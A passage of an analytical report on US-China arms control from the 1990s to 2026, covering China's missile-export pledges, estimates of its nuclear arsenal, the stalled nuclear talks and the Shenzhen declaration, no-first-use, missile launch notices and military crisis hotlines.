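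### The summits of 1997 and 1998

China made its next concessions around Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997. It promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It had issued regulations on nuclear exports in September, and it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of treaty members that agree which nuclear exports require inspection. American officials also announced that China would stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, which had received about 150 of the 400 it had ordered. The missile group's limits did not cover these missiles because their range was too short, so China had never promised to restrict them. Jiang overrode objections from the army and the arms industry.

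In return, the United States allowed its 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China to take effect the following year. Clinton also privately assured Jiang that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas" or Taiwan's membership of organisations that admit only states. He repeated this publicly in China in June 1998. At that summit, China promised to prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to "actively study" joining the missile group.

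In a different offer that spring, American officials had proposed support for Chinese membership and more satellite launches if China adopted effective export controls and ended its help to several missile programmes. China refused. Medeiros argues that the Americans had misjudged what China wanted, because by then Beijing cared more about Taiwan than about launch revenue.

Another proposed exchange supports him, because it shows that Taiwan was more than a debating point. Before the 1998 summit, the Americans offered to withhold the more advanced type of missile defence from Taiwan if China ended missile cooperation with Iran. The talks failed because the Chinese wanted a ban on all missile defence cooperation with Taiwan, which was more than Washington would concede.

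### The pledge of November 2000 and the 2002 regulations

The improvement did not last. Gary Samore, the senior official for nonproliferation on Clinton's National Security Council, told Medeiros that Chinese companies began to "ramp up" their help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended the talks. Medeiros links the lapse mainly to worsening relations with Washington, but Samore's date fits this explanation poorly, because it falls only months after a friendly summit and well before the bombing. India had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which gave China a separate reason to help Pakistan.

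When the talks resumed in 2000, Chinese officials said they had not broken the 1998 promise because the missiles China was helping Pakistan build could not carry nuclear weapons. Samore and Robert Einhorn, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, led the American side. They could threaten sanctions more severe than those of 1991 and 1993. They also warned that an unresolved dispute would harm China's relations with the next president from the start.

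On 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country, "in any way", to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these as missiles able to carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which closed the gap in the 1998 wording. It also promised to publish a list of controlled goods. The statement did not mention the Missile Technology Control Regime. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that Zhang Yuanyuan, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, said there was no "rush" to join.

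The United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, and resumed work on satellite launch licences. The waiver did not cover future transfers (Washington File, *Excerpts of Boucher Statement*, 2000). Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, objected that Clinton had waived American law for a vague promise (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*).

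The United States then accused a Chinese company of supplying parts for Pakistan's Shaheen missiles. China called the allegation groundless, but its negotiators had also argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000, though the text contained no such exception. The George W. Bush administration sanctioned the company in September 2001 and again stopped new licences for satellite launches.

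China published its missile export regulations on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit between Bush and Jiang. Kan describes the control list as modelled on the missile group's own, so Chinese law now contained a close equivalent of the annex that China had once excluded. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said the real measure of the regulations would be enforcement and "a real reduction in problematic exports", according to a transcript published by Outlook India.

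### Admission to one group but not the other

In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell reactors to a country unless all its declared nuclear facilities are under inspection. The Bush administration supported China's application despite objections in Congress. On 5 May, shortly before the group's decision, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. Pakistan did not meet the inspection rule, but the group exempted contracts signed before a member joined.

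China also applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime that year, but the members did not admit it when they met in Seoul in October. "They're not there yet," an American official told Arms Control Today, citing doubts about China's export controls. In the preceding weeks, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies.

China's export record since the 1980s is better on complete weapons than on parts and expertise. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China had stopped exporting complete missiles above the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits, and that its nuclear exports were few and under inspection. One reason was that launching satellites had become more profitable and less risky than selling missiles. But Chinese help with missile production was arguably worse in the long run than selling complete missiles, because it enabled Pakistan to make its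 own.

Responsibility also became harder to assign. In 2004 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that Chinese organisations were still involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without the Chinese government's knowledge. Karl Lee, a private Chinese trader, repeatedly sold missile technology to Iran. State-owned companies also remained on American sanctions lists, so private dealers do not account for the whole problem. By Kan's count, the Obama administration sanctioned organisations in China for weapons proliferation 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015.

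The Chinese government points to its laws, and in a December 2003 white paper it said its control lists were almost the same as those of the international supplier groups. This is a fair claim about the rules, and a large change from 1991, when China had published none. American officials mostly judged shipments, so the two governments could disagree about compliance even when neither misstated its evidence.

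### Three lessons from the 1990s

In *Three lessons for limiting China's nuclear arms* (Star Tribune, 2023), Steve Andreasen, who directed defence policy and arms control on the National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, draws three lessons from the test ban talks. He argues that Washington should first hold a formal presidential review to settle what it wants from China and what it will give. It should then send senior officials to Beijing repeatedly. Finally, it should involve China's top leaders, because the Chinese military has little interest in limits, and bring in other countries, because Beijing dislikes being isolated.

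The export talks support his first lesson. Bush approved the F-16 sale within months of obtaining the missile pledge, and Clinton's officials offered satellite launches when China wanted concessions on Taiwan. Frequent visits achieved less. Several American envoys went to Beijing between 1988 and mid-1991 and returned with assurances that meant little. That changed when sanctions and Deng's wish to end China's isolation made an agreement useful to both governments.

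The evidence for the third lesson is good on involving leaders, since Jiang overruled his own officials in both 1997 and 1998. The evidence on involving other countries is less clear. China kept its nuclear commitments, which rested on a treaty with nearly worldwide membership, better than the missile promises it made to Washington alone. But Medeiros also finds that China had come to see stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as in its own interest, and never took that view of missiles. A wider negotiation over missiles might have made refusal more embarrassing for China without making it more willing to enforce the result.

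## Talks on China's own nuclear forces, 2008 to 2026

By the early 2000s China had stopped testing nuclear weapons and had published export rules, but it has never agreed to limits on the size of its arsenal. This is partly because it demands that the United States and Russia cut theirs first. Secrecy also helps protect a smaller force, and American governments have mostly asked for information and limits while offering little that China wanted in return.

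### How large the three arsenals are

The most widely used estimates of China's nuclear arsenal come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the arsenal at around 620 warheads, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in the Bulletin in July, gives the same figure. The two estimates are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda also produced SIPRI's estimate, in *World nuclear forces* (2026).

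Newspapers often mix two kinds of warhead total. The military stockpile contains usable warheads, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia each have more than 1,000 of these retired warheads. The News and Mint reported SIPRI's figures for the three countries, and Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* quoted the Bulletin's figures for the United States and Russia.

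| Country | SIPRI, usable stockpile, January 2026 | SIPRI, total inventory, January 2026 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 | 5,042 | 3,708 usable (2023) |
| Russia | About 4,400 | 5,420 | 5,420 in total (March 2026) |
| China | About 620 | 620 | 620 (July 2026) |

The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said production had slowed, but still projected over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to missile silos that China is still bringing into service. They think the projection simply extends the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. China would have to add about 76 warheads a year to get from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, while SIPRI's estimate rose by 20 in 2025.

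American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number at a little over 200. The current forecast is at least physically possible. Outside experts estimated in 2023 that China had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, though it would need to produce more to go far beyond that.

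SIPRI points out that even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China is much closer to the other two in launchers, and has more for intercontinental missiles (about 475) than either of them, although many of its new silos may be empty.

### Meetings without limits, 2008 to 2020

American and Chinese officials opened talks on nuclear strategy in April 2008 and met occasionally over the following decade. Accounts differ on when they last met before 2023. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) dates the meeting to 2018, when officials in Beijing "exchanged views" on nuclear policy and nonproliferation. Wang, in the South China Morning Post, gives 2019. American officials quoted in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* said there had been none since the Obama administration. The accounts probably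 differ because they count different meetings as arms control. None of these meetings led to a limit on China's forces.

In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed China to go beyond exchanging views and join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. China refused on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. That argument has since weakened. By the Pentagon's 2020 estimate, China had less than a fifteenth as many warheads as the United States, and it now has about a sixth as many.

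### The consultation of November 2023

The Biden administration began with more modest requests. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States was ready to talk without preconditions. He wanted China to disclose the size and scope of its nuclear forces, notify other countries of missile launches and be more open about its build-up. Lewis (2023), in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control*, expected the talks to focus on transparency and risk reduction rather than numbers and inspections.

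Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the two delegations in Washington on 6 November. According to the State Department, the Americans stressed nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risks, including in outer space.

The Chinese summary has a different emphasis. The Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear powers, export controls, outer space, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and "regular arms control", which probably means conventional weapons. It doesn't mention the size or build-up of China's forces. It calls for "mutual respect" and for each country to respect the other's sovereignty, security and development interests.

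The only detailed account of what the Americans learned comes from a senior US official who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The official called the meeting constructive because it had taken place, but not "substantive". The Chinese delegation did not respond in substance to questions about doctrine, policy and budget, and the Americans learned nothing new about the build-up. The delegations set no date for a second meeting. Nine days after the first, Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that consultations on arms control should continue.

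No Chinese participant has given a comparable account. *China-US arms control consultations to build on trust ahead of APEC* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, welcomed the talks but quoted Chinese experts who warned of Washington's "bandit logic". Sullivan's list would have given them some grounds for caution, because Sullivan asked China to reveal information and, as Reuters reported the list, offered no restraint on American missile defences or arms sales.

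In July 2024 China halted the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026). Sullivan had complained a year earlier that China would not "compartmentalize" arms control, or keep it separate from other disagreements. Chinese negotiators had also linked the missile export talks to arms sales to Taiwan after the F-16 sale of 1992.

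The arms sales explain the timing of the suspension better than they explain China's refusal to accept limits. China had turned down three-way talks before this dispute, and it turned them down again afterwards on different grounds. Beijing also lost little by suspending the consultations, which had produced almost nothing of value to either government. That November, despite the suspension, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

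### The refusal of August 2025 and the end of New START

In August 2025 Trump said he wanted "denuclearisation" talks with Russia and China, and predicted that China would catch up with the United States within five years. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that asking China to join was "neither reasonable nor realistic", TRT reported. He said Chinese and American nuclear forces were not at the same level, and the two countries' security environments and nuclear policies were completely different.

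Guo was right about warheads. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, which it has since dropped from its reports, was 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, less than half the current American stockpile. No published estimate supports Trump's five-year prediction.

A limit is possible even though China has fewer weapons, but it is hard to choose a number. An equal ceiling near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their warheads, while one near the American level would let China build thousands more. A lower ceiling for China alone would commit it by treaty to a permanently smaller force, and a Chinese leader would have little reason to sign such a treaty without getting something valuable in exchange.

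A limit on launchers would avoid some of this difficulty. ECFR suggests that all three countries could voluntarily observe New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar ECFR cites, thinks China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. If so, China could accept the same limit as the others without dismantling anything. But ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification, and China has never opened its missile forces to the inspections that New START required.

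Britain and France also use the argument about size. Russian officials have asked for both to join any wider nuclear talks, and both have been reluctant because their arsenals are comparatively small. China's arsenal is already larger than either of theirs and is growing faster, so China will find the argument harder to use if Britain and France ever agree to take part.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026) reports that Trump had not responded to a Russian proposal to extend it by a year. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026), Washington let the treaty lapse because it insisted on a new agreement that included China. The United States has so far lost the limits on Russia without gaining any on China. Outside analysts have also lost the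 official data the treaty provided on deployed American and Russian forces.

New START's expiry also made it harder to meet China's condition that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, because both countries can now put more warheads on their existing missiles. SIPRI finds that some Americans are calling for the United States to do so in response to China's build-up. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly criticised the treaty's expiry and Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system.

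Missile defence is probably the more serious of the two complaints for China. If an attacker destroyed most of China's missiles on the ground, a defensive system would have to stop only the few left. If China agreed to a fixed number of missiles, they could become less effective as American defences improved. Soviet leaders had the same worry, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit broke down over Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. The United States and the Soviet Union still reached their 1987 missile agreement, so a dispute over defences need not block every agreement on weapons.

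### What the three leaders agreed at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. One of Trump's main aims for the trip was to start three-way talks on nuclear arms control. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court.

In the two-sentence nuclear point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in 1985. They also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no timetable, named no negotiators and agreed to no limits or cuts.

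China's position has still changed slightly. Beijing had refused to join Washington and Moscow in three-way nuclear talks, and Trump has now secured its promise to take part in a three-way dialogue. But the agreed subjects, risk reduction and preventing proliferation, are ones China was already willing to discuss. Risk reduction does not require China to disclose how many warheads it has, and preventing proliferation concerns other countries' weapons.

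Trump told Reuters on the flight home that Xi agreed with the concept of limits, but that negotiating them was "a very hard thing." Only Trump has described Xi's view this way. In public, Xi kept to the usual goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, and Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports no change in China's demand for prior cuts.

Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for communicating in a crisis. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* adds that he asked the three countries to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues. The declaration includes none of these proposals, but they give American negotiators something specific to ask about when the dialogue begins. Taiwan is likely to come up, because Xi raised it with Trump the same day and urged the major powers to respect each other's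 core interests.

### A treaty against first use

China's main counter-proposal is still the no-first-use treaty it proposed to the other four recognised nuclear powers in 1994. ECFR notes that critics consider the idea unenforceable and potentially counterproductive.

The first criticism is mostly about verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't inspect an order that a leader might give in a future war, and the same missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation. The United States would also give up more than China under the treaty, because American allies rely partly on the possibility that Washington would answer an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and China offers no ally such protection. If Washington ruled out that response, some of its allies might want their own nuclear weapons.

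China has come closest to replying by describing how its forces operate. In a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April 2026, the government wrote that its nuclear forces normally stay at a "moderate level of alert" and prepare for a counterstrike only when the country is under nuclear threat and the Central Military Commission gives the order. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, which would make a surprise first strike harder to prepare.

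This practice makes the pledge more credible than words alone would. It could also be the basis for a partly verifiable treaty. If all five powers promised to keep most warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could check missile bases for warheads. But the United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep some warheads ready for use, so they would have to change their forces much more than China would.

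China's own practice may also be changing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have had up to 34 warheads deployed in January 2026. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* finds no departure from no first use, but more interest in tactical nuclear weapons and in "early warning counterstrike", which means launching on warning of incoming missiles, before they land. If the warning was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

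It is also unclear whether China's no-first-use pledge has exceptions. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the government has abandoned its pledge, and they think the threshold for breaking it is probably high. Their judgement of China's intentions is reasonable, but it is least certain in the kind of war in which an American president would be relying on it.

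### Why secrecy protects a small force, and when it stops helping

Suppose a country has 20 long-range missiles and an enemy can destroy 18 of them in a surprise attack. Missile defences might stop the remaining two. If the enemy doesn't know where the missiles are, it will probably destroy fewer.

Keeping the total secret helps as well. An enemy that has located 20 missiles and knows there are only 20 may believe it can destroy them all. If the enemy doesn't know the total, it has to allow for missiles it hasn't found. This gives a country with a very small arsenal a sound reason to refuse even to publish a number.

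The argument weakens as the force grows. If the same attack hit 300 missiles, 30 would survive, and revealing the total would tell the enemy much less about its chances of avoiding retaliation. China also has launchers in tunnels spread across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all. They add that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it, and so less likely to overreact in a crisis.

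Secrecy about locations keeps more of its value. Mobile launchers and submarines are safer when nobody can find them, however many there are. Silos can't move, and analysts have used commercial satellite images to map 320 new ones in three northern fields. But outsiders can't reliably see which silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 do, while Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in the images they examined. While this is uncertain, an attacker might have to aim at all 320.

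China could therefore publish its total number of warheads at fairly low military risk while keeping their locations and loading secret. It might still refuse for political reasons, since an annual figure would document the build-up and give other governments a starting point for demanding limits. Britain and France no longer set much of an example, since Britain stopped publishing figures for its stockpile in 2021 and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop too.

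China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, and the need to hide missiles also does little to explain this. A national total would help outsiders estimate how many more warheads China could make, but it would not help them find launchers.

### Launch notices as the measure China does accept

A test missile can look like an attack when it first appears on early-warning sensors. Officials who already know the time and place of the launch are less likely to mistake it for one. Giving notice also reveals little about a country's arsenal. China has agreed to exchange such notices with Russia, but it decides case by case whether to notify the United States.

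In September 2024 China fired a DF-31B missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980. The missile was land-based, although ECFR describes the test as a submarine launch. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China notified the United States, France and some other countries in advance, but not Japan or the Philippines. The missile came down near French Polynesia, which is probably why China notified France.

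The second test, on 6 July 2026, did come from a submarine. This time China told Japan as well as Australia and New Zealand about the test, according to *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). New Zealand said Pacific countries had about two hours' notice. A State Department official said the United States had only a few hours' notice and too little detail.

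Foreign governments had to work out for themselves which missile China had tested. Kristensen and colleagues and the Taiwanese government identified it as a JL-2, while a Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times thought it was probably the newer JL-3. The type matters because a JL-2 fired from waters near China can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. According to the Pentagon, a JL-3 can reach the continental United States from those waters.

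Chinese officials rejected the criticism. A defence ministry spokesman said the advance notice showed "openness and transparency", according to Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "double standards", pointing out that American submarines launch strategic missiles every year.

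The complaint about double standards is a fair defence of China's right to test, but it doesn't address the complaint about notice. The United States has a standing notification agreement with Russia, and Britain and France give notice through the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles. Washington asked China for a regular notification arrangement covering all launches of intercontinental-range missiles and space rockets, which would include launches that stay over Chinese territory. China would have to keep giving notice during a dispute with the United States.

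China's agreement with Russia suggests that it doesn't object in principle to a standing duty to give notice of missile launches. Its two Pacific notices are weaker evidence, because any country that fires a missile into an ocean used by foreign ships and aircraft has practical reasons to warn others. A regular notification agreement with Washington would better test whether China will maintain a risk-reduction measure during a dispute over Taiwan. It did not do so with the consultations it began in 2023.

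## Military hotlines and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

China halted the nuclear consultations in 2024, as it had halted military talks with the United States in 2008 and 2022. Since 1998 the two militaries have set up several channels for preventing accidents and talking in emergencies. In 2015 the two presidents also promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. None of these arrangements limits weapons or allows inspections, so their value depends on how the two governments behaved after agreeing to them.

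### The maritime agreement of 1998 and the collision of 2001

The American and Chinese defence chiefs signed the first of these arrangements in Beijing in January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for working groups of specialists and annual meetings, where an admiral or general leads each delegation. Suggested subjects include search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the rules of navigation. Either government can request a special meeting about a particular concern, but the other has to agree. The agreement created no emergency line and no duty to consult after an accident.

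In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The 1998 agreement was of little use during those 11 days. A special meeting needed China's consent, and the defence attachés and diplomats who would have arranged it were already arguing about the crew. The agreement might have helped more beforehand, since it covered aircraft as well as ships and specialists could have discussed how closely fighters should approach. But its suggested agenda was mostly about ships.

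The meetings continued after the collision. The U.S. State Department (2002) described the April 2002 session as professional and cooperative. It was only the third in more than four years, although the meetings were supposed to be annual.

Neither the agreement nor the meetings settled the underlying dispute. American ships and aircraft gather intelligence in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and seabed resources. Washington considers this a lawful use of international waters and airspace, while Beijing considers it a threat to Chinese security. Officers can agree on a safe distance between aircraft, but they have no authority to decide whether American aircraft should be there. *Paradigms, Precedents, and Prospects*, a study in the China Maritime Studies series, judged that the maritime relationship was not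 working well enough, because an honest mistake at sea could still become a political crisis.

### The telephone link of 2008 and the rules of 2014

The U.S. and Chinese militaries have had a line for secure calls, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. China suspended military exchanges that October. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) lists the American "obstacles" that China blamed, including arms sales to Taiwan, legal restrictions on contacts with the Chinese military, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Some Americans were already asking whether U.S. officials valued the contacts so highly that they had given the Chinese military leverage.

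The United States, like China, has suspended military contacts. It broke them off in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, and President Clinton restored them in 1993 (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). Both governments have therefore treated military talks as something to withhold from a country whose conduct they condemn.

In June 2013 Xi Jinping suggested to Barack Obama that the two militaries explore new ways of building confidence. Blanchard reported in *China says agrees with U.S. to speed up military conduct talks* that the American cruiser *Cowpens* had to take evasive action in the South China Sea in December 2013 to avoid hitting a Chinese warship. On 19 August 2014, a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan. The Pentagon said the pilot brought his wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8's and then rolled over the top of the aircraft, passing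 within 45 feet.

Dutton (2015), in *MOUs*, argues that the intercept pushed Washington to get results before Obama's visit to Beijing that November. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* reports that the negotiations took eight weeks and included five week-long meetings. Xi's suggestion had been pending for more than a year by then, so the intercept probably did more than the summit to produce an agreement.

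The two defence ministries signed two memoranda, both voluntary. Under the first, they can notify each other of major changes in policy and strategy and invite observers to exercises. The second sets rules for ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) bases these rules on codes that both countries had already accepted, such as the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

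In September 2015 the two militaries added rules for encounters in the air, under which pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid rude language and gestures. The Macau Daily Times pointed out that there was no evidence that insults had played a part in any recent encounter. Another annex was meant to "improve and normalize" use of the telephone link, a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

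| Arrangement | Began | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement | 1998 | Annual meetings, working groups, special meetings if both agree | No emergency line |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Secure calls between the two militaries | Either military can decline a call |
| Notification memorandum | 2014 | Notice of major policy changes, observers at exercises | Voluntary and confidential |
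| Encounter rules | 2014, extended in 2015 | Safe conduct when ships or aircraft meet | Voluntary, and silent on whether the surveillance is legitimate |
| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Talks on how to prevent and manage a crisis | Fairly junior delegations |

Zhou Bo, a Chinese military scholar, welcomed the 2014 agreement as the first set of confidence-building measures between the two militaries. But in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015) called military ties the most vulnerable part of the whole relationship. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) described the rules as a step forward that would not prevent every incident, because the two countries still disagreed on fundamentals.

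Outsiders can't easily check how well the memoranda work. *In Confidence*, published by AMTI, a Washington research programme on Asian maritime affairs, explains that notices are voluntary and that the two militaries keep the contents confidential. If China gives no public warning of an exercise, it may have told the Pentagon privately or not at all, and neither would break the memoranda.

### What China cancelled in August 2022

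Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China's Foreign Ministry responded on 5 August with eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, the annual policy talks between the two defence ministries, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, illegal drugs and climate change.

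Most of these subjects had no connection with Taiwan. They were useful to Beijing because Washington wanted the cooperation. Sceptics had warned in 2009 that military contacts could be used in this way. Climate change is a partial exception, since China also has its own reasons to address it. If Beijing had chosen its response purely for military effect, it would have had little reason to include climate officials.

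The telephone link was not among the eight items, so China could say that it had left the emergency line open. But China had cancelled the two militaries' policy talks, and with them the obvious place to ask why a call had gone unanswered. Under the 2015 annex that the U.S. Department of Defense published, the militaries were supposed to discuss the circumstances of all proposed calls at a yearly assessment linked to those talks.

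Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. Maritime meetings between the two militaries resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays reporting from the South China Morning Post. The militaries had gone 20 months without these meetings.

### The unanswered call of February 2023

In early February 2023, six months after Pelosi's visit, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian research airship that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the telephone link. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

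China's defence ministry later said it had declined to talk because the United States had used force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. By this account, the equipment was not the problem; China chose not to talk, although the link existed for such moments.

Austin requested the call after the balloon had been shot down, when neither military urgently needed information to avoid a clash. Chinese leaders could ignore him at little risk. They might answer more quickly if two warships had collided and nobody in Beijing knew who was firing. The episode shows that China will refuse a call in protest, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do in a fast-moving emergency.

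The Chinese defence minister's limited authority may be another obstacle, because the Central Military Commission, not the minister, commands the armed forces. An American defence secretary can usually speak for the Pentagon as soon as he picks up the phone, but his Chinese counterpart would probably want instructions first. A faster or more secure line would not shorten that delay.

### Why the two governments value channels differently

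American officials tend to think that a channel matters most when relations are at their worst. An officer can use it to explain a pilot's mistake before the other military prepares to retaliate. In their view, militaries should keep talking during a political dispute because the dispute makes accidents more dangerous. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the region, says the maritime talks are meant only to improve safety and manage risk, not to resolve disagreements.

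Chinese officials are more suspicious of separating safety from politics. They worry that good crisis channels could encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, since American commanders would expect to contain any accident. Rules for safe encounters could also make surveillance look like a normal activity that China had accepted. Chinese officials argue that there would be far fewer encounters to manage if the United States stopped its surveillance flights.

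In a statement after talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy agreed that communication helps frontline troops act professionally and avoid miscalculation, but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance" and harassment of China, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

The history offers limited support for the worry that a hotline encourages risk-taking, though the worry is reasonable in principle. The United States was already flying surveillance missions near China in 2001, seven years before the telephone link existed. It flies them to gather intelligence and would probably continue with or without a hotline. China has a stronger argument that fewer flights would mean fewer accidents, though fewer aggressive intercepts would also reduce accidents.

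China also argues that communication depends on political trust. The events of 2022 and 2023 fit this argument, partly because of China's own decisions. But the militaries negotiated the 2014 rules for pilots within three months of a dangerous intercept, when trust was unlikely to be high. Distrust did more damage later, when political leaders had to decide whether to continue the meetings.

### The military contacts of 2025 and 2026

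Contacts recovered slowly in Donald Trump's second term. Officers held maritime talks in April 2025 and again in Hawaii that November (The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*). They reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, the kind of practical work the 1998 agreement was meant to produce. Around the same time, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, and Dong Jun, his Chinese counterpart, agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems (Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025)).

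In May 2026 Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing. He was the first Pentagon chief to join a president on such a trip since the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). Around the end of August, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang runs the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait. Their meeting ended a two-year break in contact between regional commanders, who would be more directly involved in a crisis than policy officials.

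Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments planned to speed up this work. But UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* reported that the White House left the memorandum out of its list of summit results and that the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed it by the next day.

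The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a regional bureau in the Chinese military's international office. They agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, but the Pentagon's summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) does not identify any new channel.

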